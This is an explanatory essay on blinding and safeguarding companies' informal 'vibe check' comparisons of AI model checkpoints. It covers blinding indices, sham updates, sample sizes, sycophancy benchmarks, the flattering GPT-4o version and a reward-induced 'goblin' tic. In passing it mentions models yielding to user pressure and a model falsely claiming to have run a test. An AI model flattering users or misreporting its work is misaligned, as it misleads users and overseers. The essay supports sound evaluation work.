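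The person with the key should also check that each code name points to the right model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Sonnet 5 was asked for its knowledge cutoff every day. On six days in September 2026, the model usually answered August instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer. Anthropic was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name on those days.

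One quick way to check which model is answering is to ask for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that models tend to repeat their own odd choices, so one model might keep answering "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". Forty answers identified the exact model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. When Parikh tested 96 services that offered open models, one was running Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. The method would catch a mix-up like that, but two checkpoints from the same training run may answer too similarly for it to separate them.

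### Analysing the results before opening the key

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a mistake that physicists use blind analysis to prevent. An experimenter gets a result that disagrees with the accepted theory, looks for a bug and probably finds one. They keep fixing bugs until the result agrees, and then stop. Every bug may have been real, but the final result is biased towards the theory because the experimenter would not have searched so hard if the first result had agreed with it.

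A team whose checkpoint loses a comparison could easily do the same. It might discover that the harness had cut off some long answers, fix this and rerun the comparison, though nobody would have looked for the problem if the checkpoint had won.

Physicists searching for a rare particle decay can hide the region of the data where it would appear until they have set their rules for which events to count, as *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains. A company can likewise decide which sessions to exclude, such as those that crashed, before it knows which version the exclusions would help.

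In another method, software adds a secret, fixed number to the result. The physicists can still check their work for errors, but they don't know the true value until they remove the number. In a model comparison, the person with the key could translate everyone's code names into X and Y for the analyst without revealing which model is new. The analyst should not read the testers' comments until the ratings are final, because a remark about X's short answers might reveal which model X is.

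According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), physicists must agree to accept the unblinded result without changing the analysis. To avoid surprises, they sometimes tune the analysis on a small, planned part of the data, which they exclude from the final result. A company could use its first 20 comparisons this way to find faults in the harness. If it finds a serious fault only after unblinding, it should report both the original and corrected results.

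Some physicists doubt that blinding is worth the trouble. Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman reviewed blind analysis in 2005 and couldn't say conclusively whether bias had affected measurements in their field. They recommended blinding anyway, citing Pfungst's work with Clever Hans. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) calls this overkill, because the bias may not exist and blinding can make errors and unexpected results much harder to notice.

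An AI company has more reason to worry about bias than a particle physics experiment does, because a tester's preference is far more subjective than a detector reading. But testers who don't know what changed are more likely to miss faults. The company can reduce this risk by having some staff take part in the blind comparison while others, who know exactly what changed, look for faults.

### Telling testers a little at a time

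The same person can also do both jobs if the company controls when they receive information. Forensic scientists use a method called linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed. An examiner looks at the evidence from the crime scene before seeing material from the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. An expert who began with the suspect's writing might look for similarities and overlook differences.

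The FBI made this kind of mistake in 2004, when it wrongly matched the lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. According to the inquiry, as quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later focused on a linear approach at least partly in response to that finding.

A company could have its testers work in three stages. First, they compare the versions blind and submit a preference they can't change. Next, they learn what the new version is supposed to improve, such as memory in long sessions, and try to cause failures in that area. Finally, they learn which version is new and can investigate anything that still puzzles them. The company would use only the first stage to decide which version is better, but would collect bug reports from all three.

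The expanded form of the method also ranks information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. By that standard, a tester should learn that the new version stores files differently before seeing its benchmark scores, and should hear colleagues' opinions last.

### Sham updates

In a blind comparison, a company can test both its procedure and its testers with sham updates, occasionally giving someone the same model under both code names. If testers prefer whichever version they tried first in 60% of these identical pairs, order matters and the company must balance it. Written comments can also show how much people read into chance differences between answers, such as when a tester calls one of two identical models "much sharper."

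The company could measure expectation bias by giving testers one model under two labels, "current" and "new", and asking them to rate each. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of one point and the "new" label raises ratings by half a point, the company would need about 63 pairs of ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Sixteen testers could supply those in four rounds if their ratings from different rounds were independent.

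Drug researchers sometimes mislead participants in a similar way. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, the researchers told participants that they might get a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a sedative. They gave everyone either psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms, or a placebo. The deception made it harder for participants to know which effects to expect. A pharmacist who knew the treatments held the codes, but the investigators and site staff did not know who got which treatment.

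People feeling tricked would do more harm to an employer than to a drug trial, so it would be better to tell staff in advance that some updates will be shams, without saying which. Staff may then doubt every announcement. This will probably make the measured bias smaller than the bias in ordinary dogfooding, but it should also make their ratings of real updates less biased. The method won't work on the people who trained the checkpoint, since they know whether there is a new one.

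### How many comparisons a company needs

If testers can't tell two versions apart in quality, each version should win about half of the comparisons. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect a real preference depends on p, the share of comparisons that the better version wins in the long run:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Halving the gap between p and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

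| True preference for the better version | Independent comparisons needed | For each of 16 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 3 |
| 60% | 194 | 13 |
| 55% | 783 | 49 |

A typical vibe check is far smaller than this. If each of the 16 testers gives one overall verdict, at least 13 have to agree for the result to be statistically significant. If the better version's true win rate is 60%, that happens only about 7% of the time. The true win rate would have to be about 85% to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

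The table also assumes that a tester's 13 comparisons are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who likes short answers may choose the terser version all 13 times. If any two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then 208 comparisons from 16 testers are equivalent to only about 95 independent ones. Even unlimited comparisons from those 16 people would be equivalent to at most 160, so to reach 194 the company would need more testers, such as 33 making 13 comparisons each. The correlation matters less if the company only wants to know what those 16 people prefer, but it usually wants to predict what others will prefer.

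Testers also get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people judged whether news articles were real and whether a person had written them, and their accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. Comparing two models may be more tiring, so 49 comparisons are too many for one sitting. If each comparison takes a day of real work, with one version in the morning and the other in the afternoon, even 13 comparisons take more than two working weeks.

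A company that can't run this many comparisons can still use blind testing to detect large differences. It should treat a narrow win as a tie and choose between the versions on other grounds, such as cost or safety results.

### How testers recognise a version

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models on Chatbot Arena questions such as "Who are you?" and traced 64 private models to their developers, but could not trace 14 others. Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and a company could do the same in its internal comparisons.

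A system prompt can stop a model from giving its name. Developers who release models anonymously set them up to use only a code name, and *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites community tests in which such models never revealed their identity, even when people tried to trick them. But testers may still be able to tell two versions apart by asking about recent events, because the newer version's training data may cover a later period. Parikh's one-word questions would also work, especially for someone who remembers how the old version answers them. Adding a system prompt lowered that method's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, which isn't enough to stop it from working.

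Some people will try to find out which version they are testing. *Implications for blinding in clinical trials with THC-containing cannabinoids* reports interviews with 53 people who took part in a trial of a cannabis-based medicine. Eight had thought about testing themselves for the drug, one had done so twice during treatment, and three more had done so after it ended. Two people denied testing themselves after admitting it earlier. A company should explain to its testers why the blinding matters, and also search their conversations with the model for questions that would reveal the version.

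Testers may recognise a version without trying, because models have distinctive styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so word choice accounts for much of the style.

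Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. For pairs of sizes, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Successive checkpoints of one model may be more alike than these different sizes, unless the training was meant to change the style.

These results are for trained classifiers, and people seem to do much worse. When the researchers informally tried to tell two models apart themselves, they were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

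Experience probably helps people recognise a model's writing. Participants in Loth and colleagues' study couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a model had written an article. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that frequent users were very good at a similar task, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Staff at an AI company are more like those five than like the general public, although telling a model from a person is different from telling two versions of a model apart. No published study appears to have tested whether staff can recognise their own company's checkpoints.

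Work with AI detectors suggests which differences are easiest to notice. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the source of a single text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The detectors pointed to small habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of straight and curly quotation marks. But even the best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

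That last figure makes blinding look easier than it is. The detectors had to name a new model from memory, while a tester has used the old version for months and only needs to notice which of two versions seems unfamiliar. Once the tester spots a telltale habit, they can recognise the version in every later comparison.

### Trials of drugs that people can feel

Medical researchers call this problem functional unblinding. It happens when people work out from the effects of a treatment which one they received. It is especially common in trials of psychedelics and MDMA (ecstasy), because their effects are hard to miss.

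Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues (2023), in *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD*, gave patients therapy with either MDMA or a placebo. Among those who answered when asked at the end which they had received, 49 of 52 in the MDMA group and 33 of 44 in the placebo group were right. In a trial of psilocybin for alcohol problems, participants guessed their treatment correctly 93.6% of the time after the first session and 94.7% after the second, according to *Virtual reality and psychedelics*. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* cites a trial in which staff also correctly identified the treatment in 28 of 29 cases, even though the researchers had chosen niacin, a vitamin, as the placebo to help preserve the blinding.

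Small doses are easier to hide. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* reports an experiment in which people took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD or 20 micrograms in different sessions, and guessed at the end of each session which they had taken. They identified the 20-microgram dose 61% of the time, clearly better than the 33% expected by chance. They identified the 10-microgram dose 38% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

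If model updates work in the same way, blinding will fail more often the more a new version differs from the old one. That would help companies somewhat, because informal judgement matters most when candidates are close. A company can also test several new checkpoints at once, so that even if testers recognise them all as new, they won't know which one the team hopes to release.

Blinding may also weaken with time. *Effects of psilocybin microdosing on awe and aesthetic experiences* reports a trial of very small doses in which 20 of 30 participants correctly guessed their condition after the first few weeks, and 23 of 30 did after the second period. Testers have many more chances to identify a version during a month of dogfooding than during an afternoon's vibe check.

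Researchers often don't check whether their blinding worked. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review of 112 psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which assessed blinding. A trial can therefore be reported as blind even when most participants know what they took. Similarly, an AI company that uses code names but never asks testers to guess which model they are using could wrongly assume that its comparison is blind.

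### Measuring how well the blinding worked

The statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a simple measure in 2004. For each group in a trial, Bang's blinding index is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all testers in the group

The blinding index is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong guesses, divided by the total number of testers, including those who are unsure. It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and about 0 if people guess at random. If 40 testers each compare two versions, and 28 correctly identify the new one, 8 choose the wrong one and 4 are unsure, the index is (28 − 8) / 40, or 0.5.

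The table compares this with the MDMA trial and with *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a trial of a drug with less obvious effects.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI testers in the example | 28 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| MDMA with therapy | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Placebo with therapy | 33 | 9 | 2 | 0.55 |
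| Pramipexole | 18 | 15 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Placebo in the pramipexole trial | 26 | 8 | 5 | 0.46 |

There is no agreed limit for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats an index between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* accepts values up to 0.30. The example's 0.5 is too high by either standard, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But with only 16 testers, an index of 0 could have an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a small company would have to combine guesses from several comparisons to learn much.

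The index is harder to interpret when each tester uses only one version. Suppose 40 people use the new version and 40 use the old one, and in both groups 28 think they have the new version, 8 think they have the old one and 4 are unsure. The index is 0.5 for the first group and −0.5 for the second, even though the testers can't tell the versions apart and most of them just hope or assume they have the new one. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that people with no information would choose each answer equally often. A company should therefore look at both groups' values. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* describes adding them, which gives 0 here. This problem mostly disappears when each tester compares both versions under random code names, because hoping to have the new version doesn't help anyone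 identify it.

People who answer "unsure" may also have a real suspicion. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* notes that people may choose this answer to seem balanced. In a surgical trial with 13 people in each group, researchers asked those who said they didn't know to guess anyway. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports that the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other, though in groups this small a few answers could change the index a lot. A company could let testers say they are unsure, then ask for their best guess and how confident they are.

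### When testers guess right because the model is better

A high index doesn't prove that the ratings are biased. If the new version fixes a bug that the old one couldn't, a tester may prefer it for that reason and then correctly guess that it is new. That guess didn't bias the rating, because it followed from the preference. But the index would be the same if the tester had recognised the new version by its use of dashes and rated it higher because it was new.

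Participants in drug trials often guess which treatment they got from how much better they feel. Of the 26 people on placebo who guessed correctly in the pramipexole trial, 20 mentioned a lack of improvement, sometimes along with few or no side effects. In the MDMA group, 45 of 52 people cited a positive mental or emotional effect. This could mean their symptoms had improved, they had felt the drug itself, or both.

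Early guesses help separate these possibilities. After three or four prompts, testers have seen a version's style but usually know little about its quality, so a high index at that point suggests that something superficial gave the version away. The company should also ask testers for their reasons, since "It uses fewer headings" suggests a leak, while "it found the time-zone error" suggests a real improvement. However, asking for a guess may make testers think more about which version they have. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* describes a fertility-procedure study that randomly assigned women to guess their treatment early or late. A company could randomize its testers in the same way to see whether the early question affects their ratings.

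Sham updates, in which an unchanged model is labeled "new", can help estimate how much the belief that a version is new affects its ratings. Suppose the false label raised ratings by 0.3 points in earlier shams. Testers then rate a real update 0.9 points above the old version, and most of them guess correctly which is which. If believing the update is new adds about as much to its ratings as the false label did, at least 0.6 points of the lead must come from something else. But if the false label had raised ratings by 0.8 points, that belief could explain nearly all of the lead. The estimate is rough because staff may hope for more from a major release than from the minor update a sham imitates.

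Comparing the ratings of testers who guessed correctly with those of testers who didn't can mislead, although *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* recommends planning such an analysis in advance. People who liked the new version are more likely to guess that it is new, so those who guessed correctly will seem more enthusiastic even if their expectations had no effect. Shams avoid this problem because the company decides what testers believe before they rate anything.

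### Hiding a model's style

A company could also try to make the two versions' answers look alike, which researchers call style normalisation. It might tell both models to write short answers in plain text, or have another model rewrite all the answers in one style.

In August 2025, an anonymous developer set up a website where people could compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o blind. Both models were told to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell which was which. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, even though many users were demanding GPT-4o back at the time. People who post their results aren't a random sample, however. Asking for short, plain answers may also have removed much of the warm, expansive style that many GPT-4o fans preferred.

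A classifier can still usually tell which model wrote an answer after mild normalisation. In a test with four models, Sun and colleagues found that limiting answers to one short paragraph reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and requiring plain text reduced it to 91.4%. With the five chatbots, accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers. Summarising them in one paragraph reduced it to 58.1%, still far better than guessing. People may be easier to fool than classifiers if they rely on obvious features such as length and headings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

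The more serious problem with rewriting answers in a neutral tone is that a vibe check is partly meant to judge style. Tone, length and formatting affect users, and some faults appear mainly there. OpenAI's experts noticed that HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, felt off. If another model had neutralized HH's answers, it might have deleted the flattery, and the experts might have approved a version that users would never receive. Rewriting can also add mistakes or remove useful details.

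For the main comparison, a company should hide things that aren't part of the model's behaviour, such as its name and the speed of the server, but leave its style unchanged. It can then run a second comparison with the style of the answers normalised to find out why testers prefer one version. If the new version wins 65% of the ordinary comparisons but only 52% of the normalised ones, most of its advantage probably comes from style. If it wins about 65% of both, testers probably prefer the content of its answers.

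## Safeguards against the testers' own taste

Blinding doesn't stop testers from favouring a trait they like, such as dry humour. A company can limit how much their taste affects its decisions, and check their verdicts against the judgments of people who don't share that taste and against evidence that doesn't depend on it.

### Using the vibe check as a veto

The simplest safeguard is to let testers reject a checkpoint but not choose one. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, testers added half a point for each standard deviation of humour, and the company released the checkpoint a single rater scored highest. The company could instead set a minimum rating that nine checkpoints in ten would normally reach, reject any that fall short, and pick one of the rest at random.

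Removing the bottom tenth of a normal distribution raises the mean of the rest by about 0.195 standard deviations, or 0.29 points here. Quality accounts for 0.13 points of that increase, and the remaining checkpoints are only 0.07 standard deviations funnier than the original ten on average.

| How the company chooses | Quality above average | Humour above average |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the top-rated checkpoint | 1.03 | 0.51 |
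| Rejects the bottom tenth, then picks at random | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Rejects the bottom tenth, then ranks the rest by a test that humour doesn't affect | about 1.1 | about 0.01 |

The veto makes less use of the ratings but leaves them just as biased. In both of the first two rows, the company gets about two points of quality for each standard deviation of humour. It therefore has to rank the remaining checkpoints by other measures. The last row assumes a test that is as noisy as one rater but unaffected by humour, which the company may not have. If it uses an A/B test instead, it replaces its staff's taste with its users'.

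Testers' taste can also protect a bad model from a veto. Suppose a fault puts a checkpoint's quality three points below average. If its humour is average, a single rater will score it below the minimum 86% of the time. If the checkpoint is two standard deviations funnier than average, that falls to 53%. A veto is therefore better based on a specific fault, shown in a saved conversation, than on a low overall rating. A tester who likes a model can still report that it claimed to have run a test when it hadn't.

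False alarms do little harm when a company has nine other candidates, but they delay the launch when it has only one. They are more common when a single tester can block a release. If each of 16 testers objects to 5% of good checkpoints, at least one of them will object to 56% of good checkpoints. Requiring two objections reduces this to 19%. If each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault, requiring two objections lowers the chance of catching it only slightly, from 99.7% to 97%. These figures assume that the testers decide independently. Two objections are weaker evidence of a fault if the testers share a dislike or influence each other in a chat channel.

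After April 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block its launch. No company has published a record of its vetoes, so the main arguments for having them are this arithmetic and the warning about HH.

### What outside testers add

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links people's ratings of AI models to detailed profiles of the raters. It contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people, who came from 75 countries according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that used the data. Each person first described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, then rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

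A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), has since measured how much the ranking of models depends on who rates them. It had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

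Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so chance probably explains some of the movement. Chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity, since the groups were similar in size. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and so benefits if companies want varied raters. Their results still give a company with mostly young staff a good reason to ask some older people before choosing between two close checkpoints.

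Outside testers have tastes too, even without a stake in the launch. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini different system prompts and randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the resulting versions. One prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without a special prompt. The participants nevertheless found it less respectful and gave it lower ratings for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of five) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

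The participants never saw the accuracy test, so they didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The prompts may have changed both the model's warmth and how often it agreed, and the study can't separate the two. Still, the participants' ratings would have steered a company that relied on them away from the version that performed better under pressure.

Mixing staff and outsiders averages their tastes without removing them. Suppose staff add half a point for each standard deviation of humour and nothing for flattery, while outsiders add half a point for each standard deviation of flattery and nothing for humour. If the company pools ratings from equal numbers of staff and outsiders and the noise stays the same, the winner among ten candidates will be about 0.26 standard deviations above average in both traits, instead of 0.51 in one of them. Reporting the groups separately is more useful. If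 staff prefer one checkpoint and outsiders the other, taste may be deciding the result, and the company can look for the trait responsible.

Paying strangers to test a model costs little. At the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid, 200 conversations of 20 minutes each would cost about £600. It is harder to keep an unreleased model secret when strangers are testing it, or to get them to use it for weeks on work they care about.

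### A written standard and a test for sycophancy

With a written standard, testers judge whether an answer follows a rule rather than whether they like it, which may have helped OpenAI's experts to judge HH. A standard takes little effort to apply once it exists, but its writers may share the testers' tastes. Rules such as "be warm" also leave testers to decide how much warmth is right.

A targeted test is more precise for a pleasing trait that the company already knows about. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models, with their reasoning modes off, on 200 questions. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer for three turns, using wording fixed in advance. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The pressure took 13 forms, including plain repetition, appeals to authority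 and displays of despair. Two other models graded every reply. Where they agreed, the majority of three human annotators reached the same verdict in 118 of 120 sampled cases.

The table shows how often a model that hadn't already endorsed the user's answer did so by the end.

| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a settled fact | 1.3% |
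| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that a single clue could refute | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that needed 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknown | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The average over all these conversations was 13.2%, which doesn't reflect the extremes. A company that tested only facts would conclude that its model hardly ever gives in, while one that tested only personal choices would see a serious problem, although some of those choices may have been sensible and the benchmark has no right answers for them. The models also differed greatly on personal choices, from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

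The results for puzzles could mislead a company comparing checkpoints. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they reliably could. When Yang and colleagues gave two of the models as much reasoning as possible, neither accepted any wrong answers to reasoning problems. A new checkpoint may therefore score better on this part of the test because it has become better at logic, without becoming less sycophantic.

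How readily a model gives in also depends on the form of the pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked ten models for verdicts on moral dilemmas, then compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who questioned the verdict without offering one. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38 percentage points when users stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when they questioned the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A company that ran only one version of the test could easily choose the wrong checkpoint. Yang and colleagues found that the wording of the pressure made little difference, but their users always named the answer they wanted.

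### Goblins

A targeted test also can't find a trait that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports, for example, that starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, yet no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked.

After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175%. The company wasn't very worried until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed another increase. It then traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended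 to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit had also spread to answers in other styles.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Staff who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. This is good evidence for open-ended testing, because once someone had named the trait, it could be measured with little more than a word count. But OpenAI says that the goblins "were funny at first", and the habit lasted through several releases. Staff who find a quirk charming may notice it without reporting it. A company could ask testers what they found unusually likeable as well as what bothered them, and count how often those traits appear in each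 version.

### Waiting to see whether the answer worked

A company can rely less on anyone's taste by checking later whether the code worked or the advice held up. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tracks its agent's "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. Delayed measures can also tell systems apart. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted code contributions for 90 days and found that coding agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of quality and maintenance.

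However, the result can depend on how researchers analyse the data. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people modified code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, no more than would be expected by chance. A company should therefore fix its method in advance, as in a blind comparison. Survival also doesn't guarantee quality, since bad code can survive because nobody has looked at it again.

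The same problem affects advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could lead people to believe something false, or to hand over personal decisions and moral judgements to the model. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the model's words against their own values, often with regret. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then written that "it wasn't me".

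But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. Asking people again after a month helps only if they have discovered the mistake by then. For questions of fact, the company needs to check the answer itself.

A company that waits 90 days for results can't use them to choose between checkpoints this week. It can instead test models on old problems whose outcomes it already knows, such as a bug that took three attempts to fix properly, or it can simulate the outcomes. *RLHS* (2025) trained models on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. Models trained on immediate feedback satisfied people more at the time, but those trained with hindsight were more useful and left people with less regret. Simulations can be wrong, but the company can use real outcomes from its last release to check whether its quicker tests measure the right thing.

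### Keeping score of the testers

A company can learn whose unease to take seriously by having testers write down predictions and checking them against the results. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast the results of 15 variations of an experiment on effort and pay. Academic rank, citations and field were unrelated to accuracy. Forecasters' accuracy on some questions was a better guide to their accuracy on others, and it helped to identify a group of non-experts who beat the experts on new questions. This suggests a company shouldn't assume its most senior testers are its best ones.

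Suppose that testers give the probability that each new checkpoint has a serious fault, which the company later confirms or rules out. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0, so lower is better. Two of ten checkpoints turn out to be faulty:

| Tester | Probability for the two faulty checkpoints | Probability for the eight good ones | Brier score |
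|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, always hopeful | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Pete, always doubtful | 80% | 80% | 0.52 |
| A colleague who can tell them apart | 70% | 10% | 0.03 |

Joan scores much better than Pete, but only because most checkpoints are good. Neither can tell a faulty checkpoint from a good one. The company should therefore also check whether a tester's probabilities were higher for the checkpoints that proved faulty.

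Ten checkpoints are too few to separate skill from luck. By the same formula as for blind comparisons, a company would need about 47 independent yes-or-no predictions to tell a tester who is right 70% of the time from one who guesses. Major releases are too rare for this, so testers should predict smaller things, such as whether a future test will find that a checkpoint agrees with users more than the last one did.

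Testers who are scored on how well they predict user ratings will learn to recognise what users like, including flattery, so the company needs to choose carefully what it asks testers to predict. It also has to investigate the checkpoints it rejects, or it will never find out which vetoes were mistaken. It can do this with offline tests, without releasing a suspect model to the public.

Relying on a single top tester may be unwise, even with good records. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging works less well when everyone has the same taste, so the records are most useful for finding testers who are often right when the rest of the group is wrong.

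### Separating builders from approvers

People who have spent months on a checkpoint have reasons to want it released, and they may also have built it to their own taste. Education research offers some evidence that developers' evaluations favour their own work. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found that studies of school programmes showed substantially larger benefits when developers had run or paid for them than when they were independent, and the difference wasn't simply because the developers' programmes were better. The gap was 70% in a draft of the study, according to St. Cloud State University's *The dark side of education research*.

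In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf said that fraud explained only some cases and that developers "believe in" their products and want a study that shows them at their best. Wolf also suspected that companies relabel failed trials as pilots and don't publish them. A one-page summary of the study from SREE (2020), a society for education researchers, recommends registering each evaluation in advance. An AI team could similarly dismiss a bad vibe check as a practice run, so someone outside the team should record each test before it starts.

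The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to vibe checks, because they aren't published trials and companies don't sell their internal verdicts. Having someone else approve the checkpoint doesn't remove tastes that the whole company shares, or its interest in launching on time. The approvers also need the authority to stop a release, since OpenAI released HH even though its experts objected.

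Builders know where a checkpoint is most likely to fail, so excluding them completely would waste that knowledge. They can list the weaknesses they suspect and help look for faults, but leave the decision to others. In a small company, two teams could approve each other's checkpoints, though each might go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment.

### Keeping the check quick and open-ended

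One objection is that these safeguards would turn a vibe check into another slow metric. Testers now follow up whatever seems odd, and can do it in an afternoon. If they had to fill in a form, wait for an outside panel and worry about their prediction scores, they might stop exploring and look only for faults that count toward those scores.

Some of the safeguards don't change how testers talk to the model. A tester can talk to it freely, then spend five minutes writing down a verdict, a probability of a serious fault and anything else that seemed strange, with a saved example if there is one. Treating the result as a veto and having someone outside the training team make the decision take no extra time. A company could start all of these with its next checkpoint.

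The sycophancy tests can run automatically while staff talk to the model. Outside panels and delayed outcomes take longer, so they suit major releases and reviews of past decisions better than small updates. Of these safeguards, prediction scores are the most likely to narrow what testers look for. To limit this, the company could leave the open comments unscored and keep the scores out of pay and promotion decisions.

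The company should keep testers' verdicts out of the training reward, because part of a vibe check's value is that nobody has trained the model to pass it.
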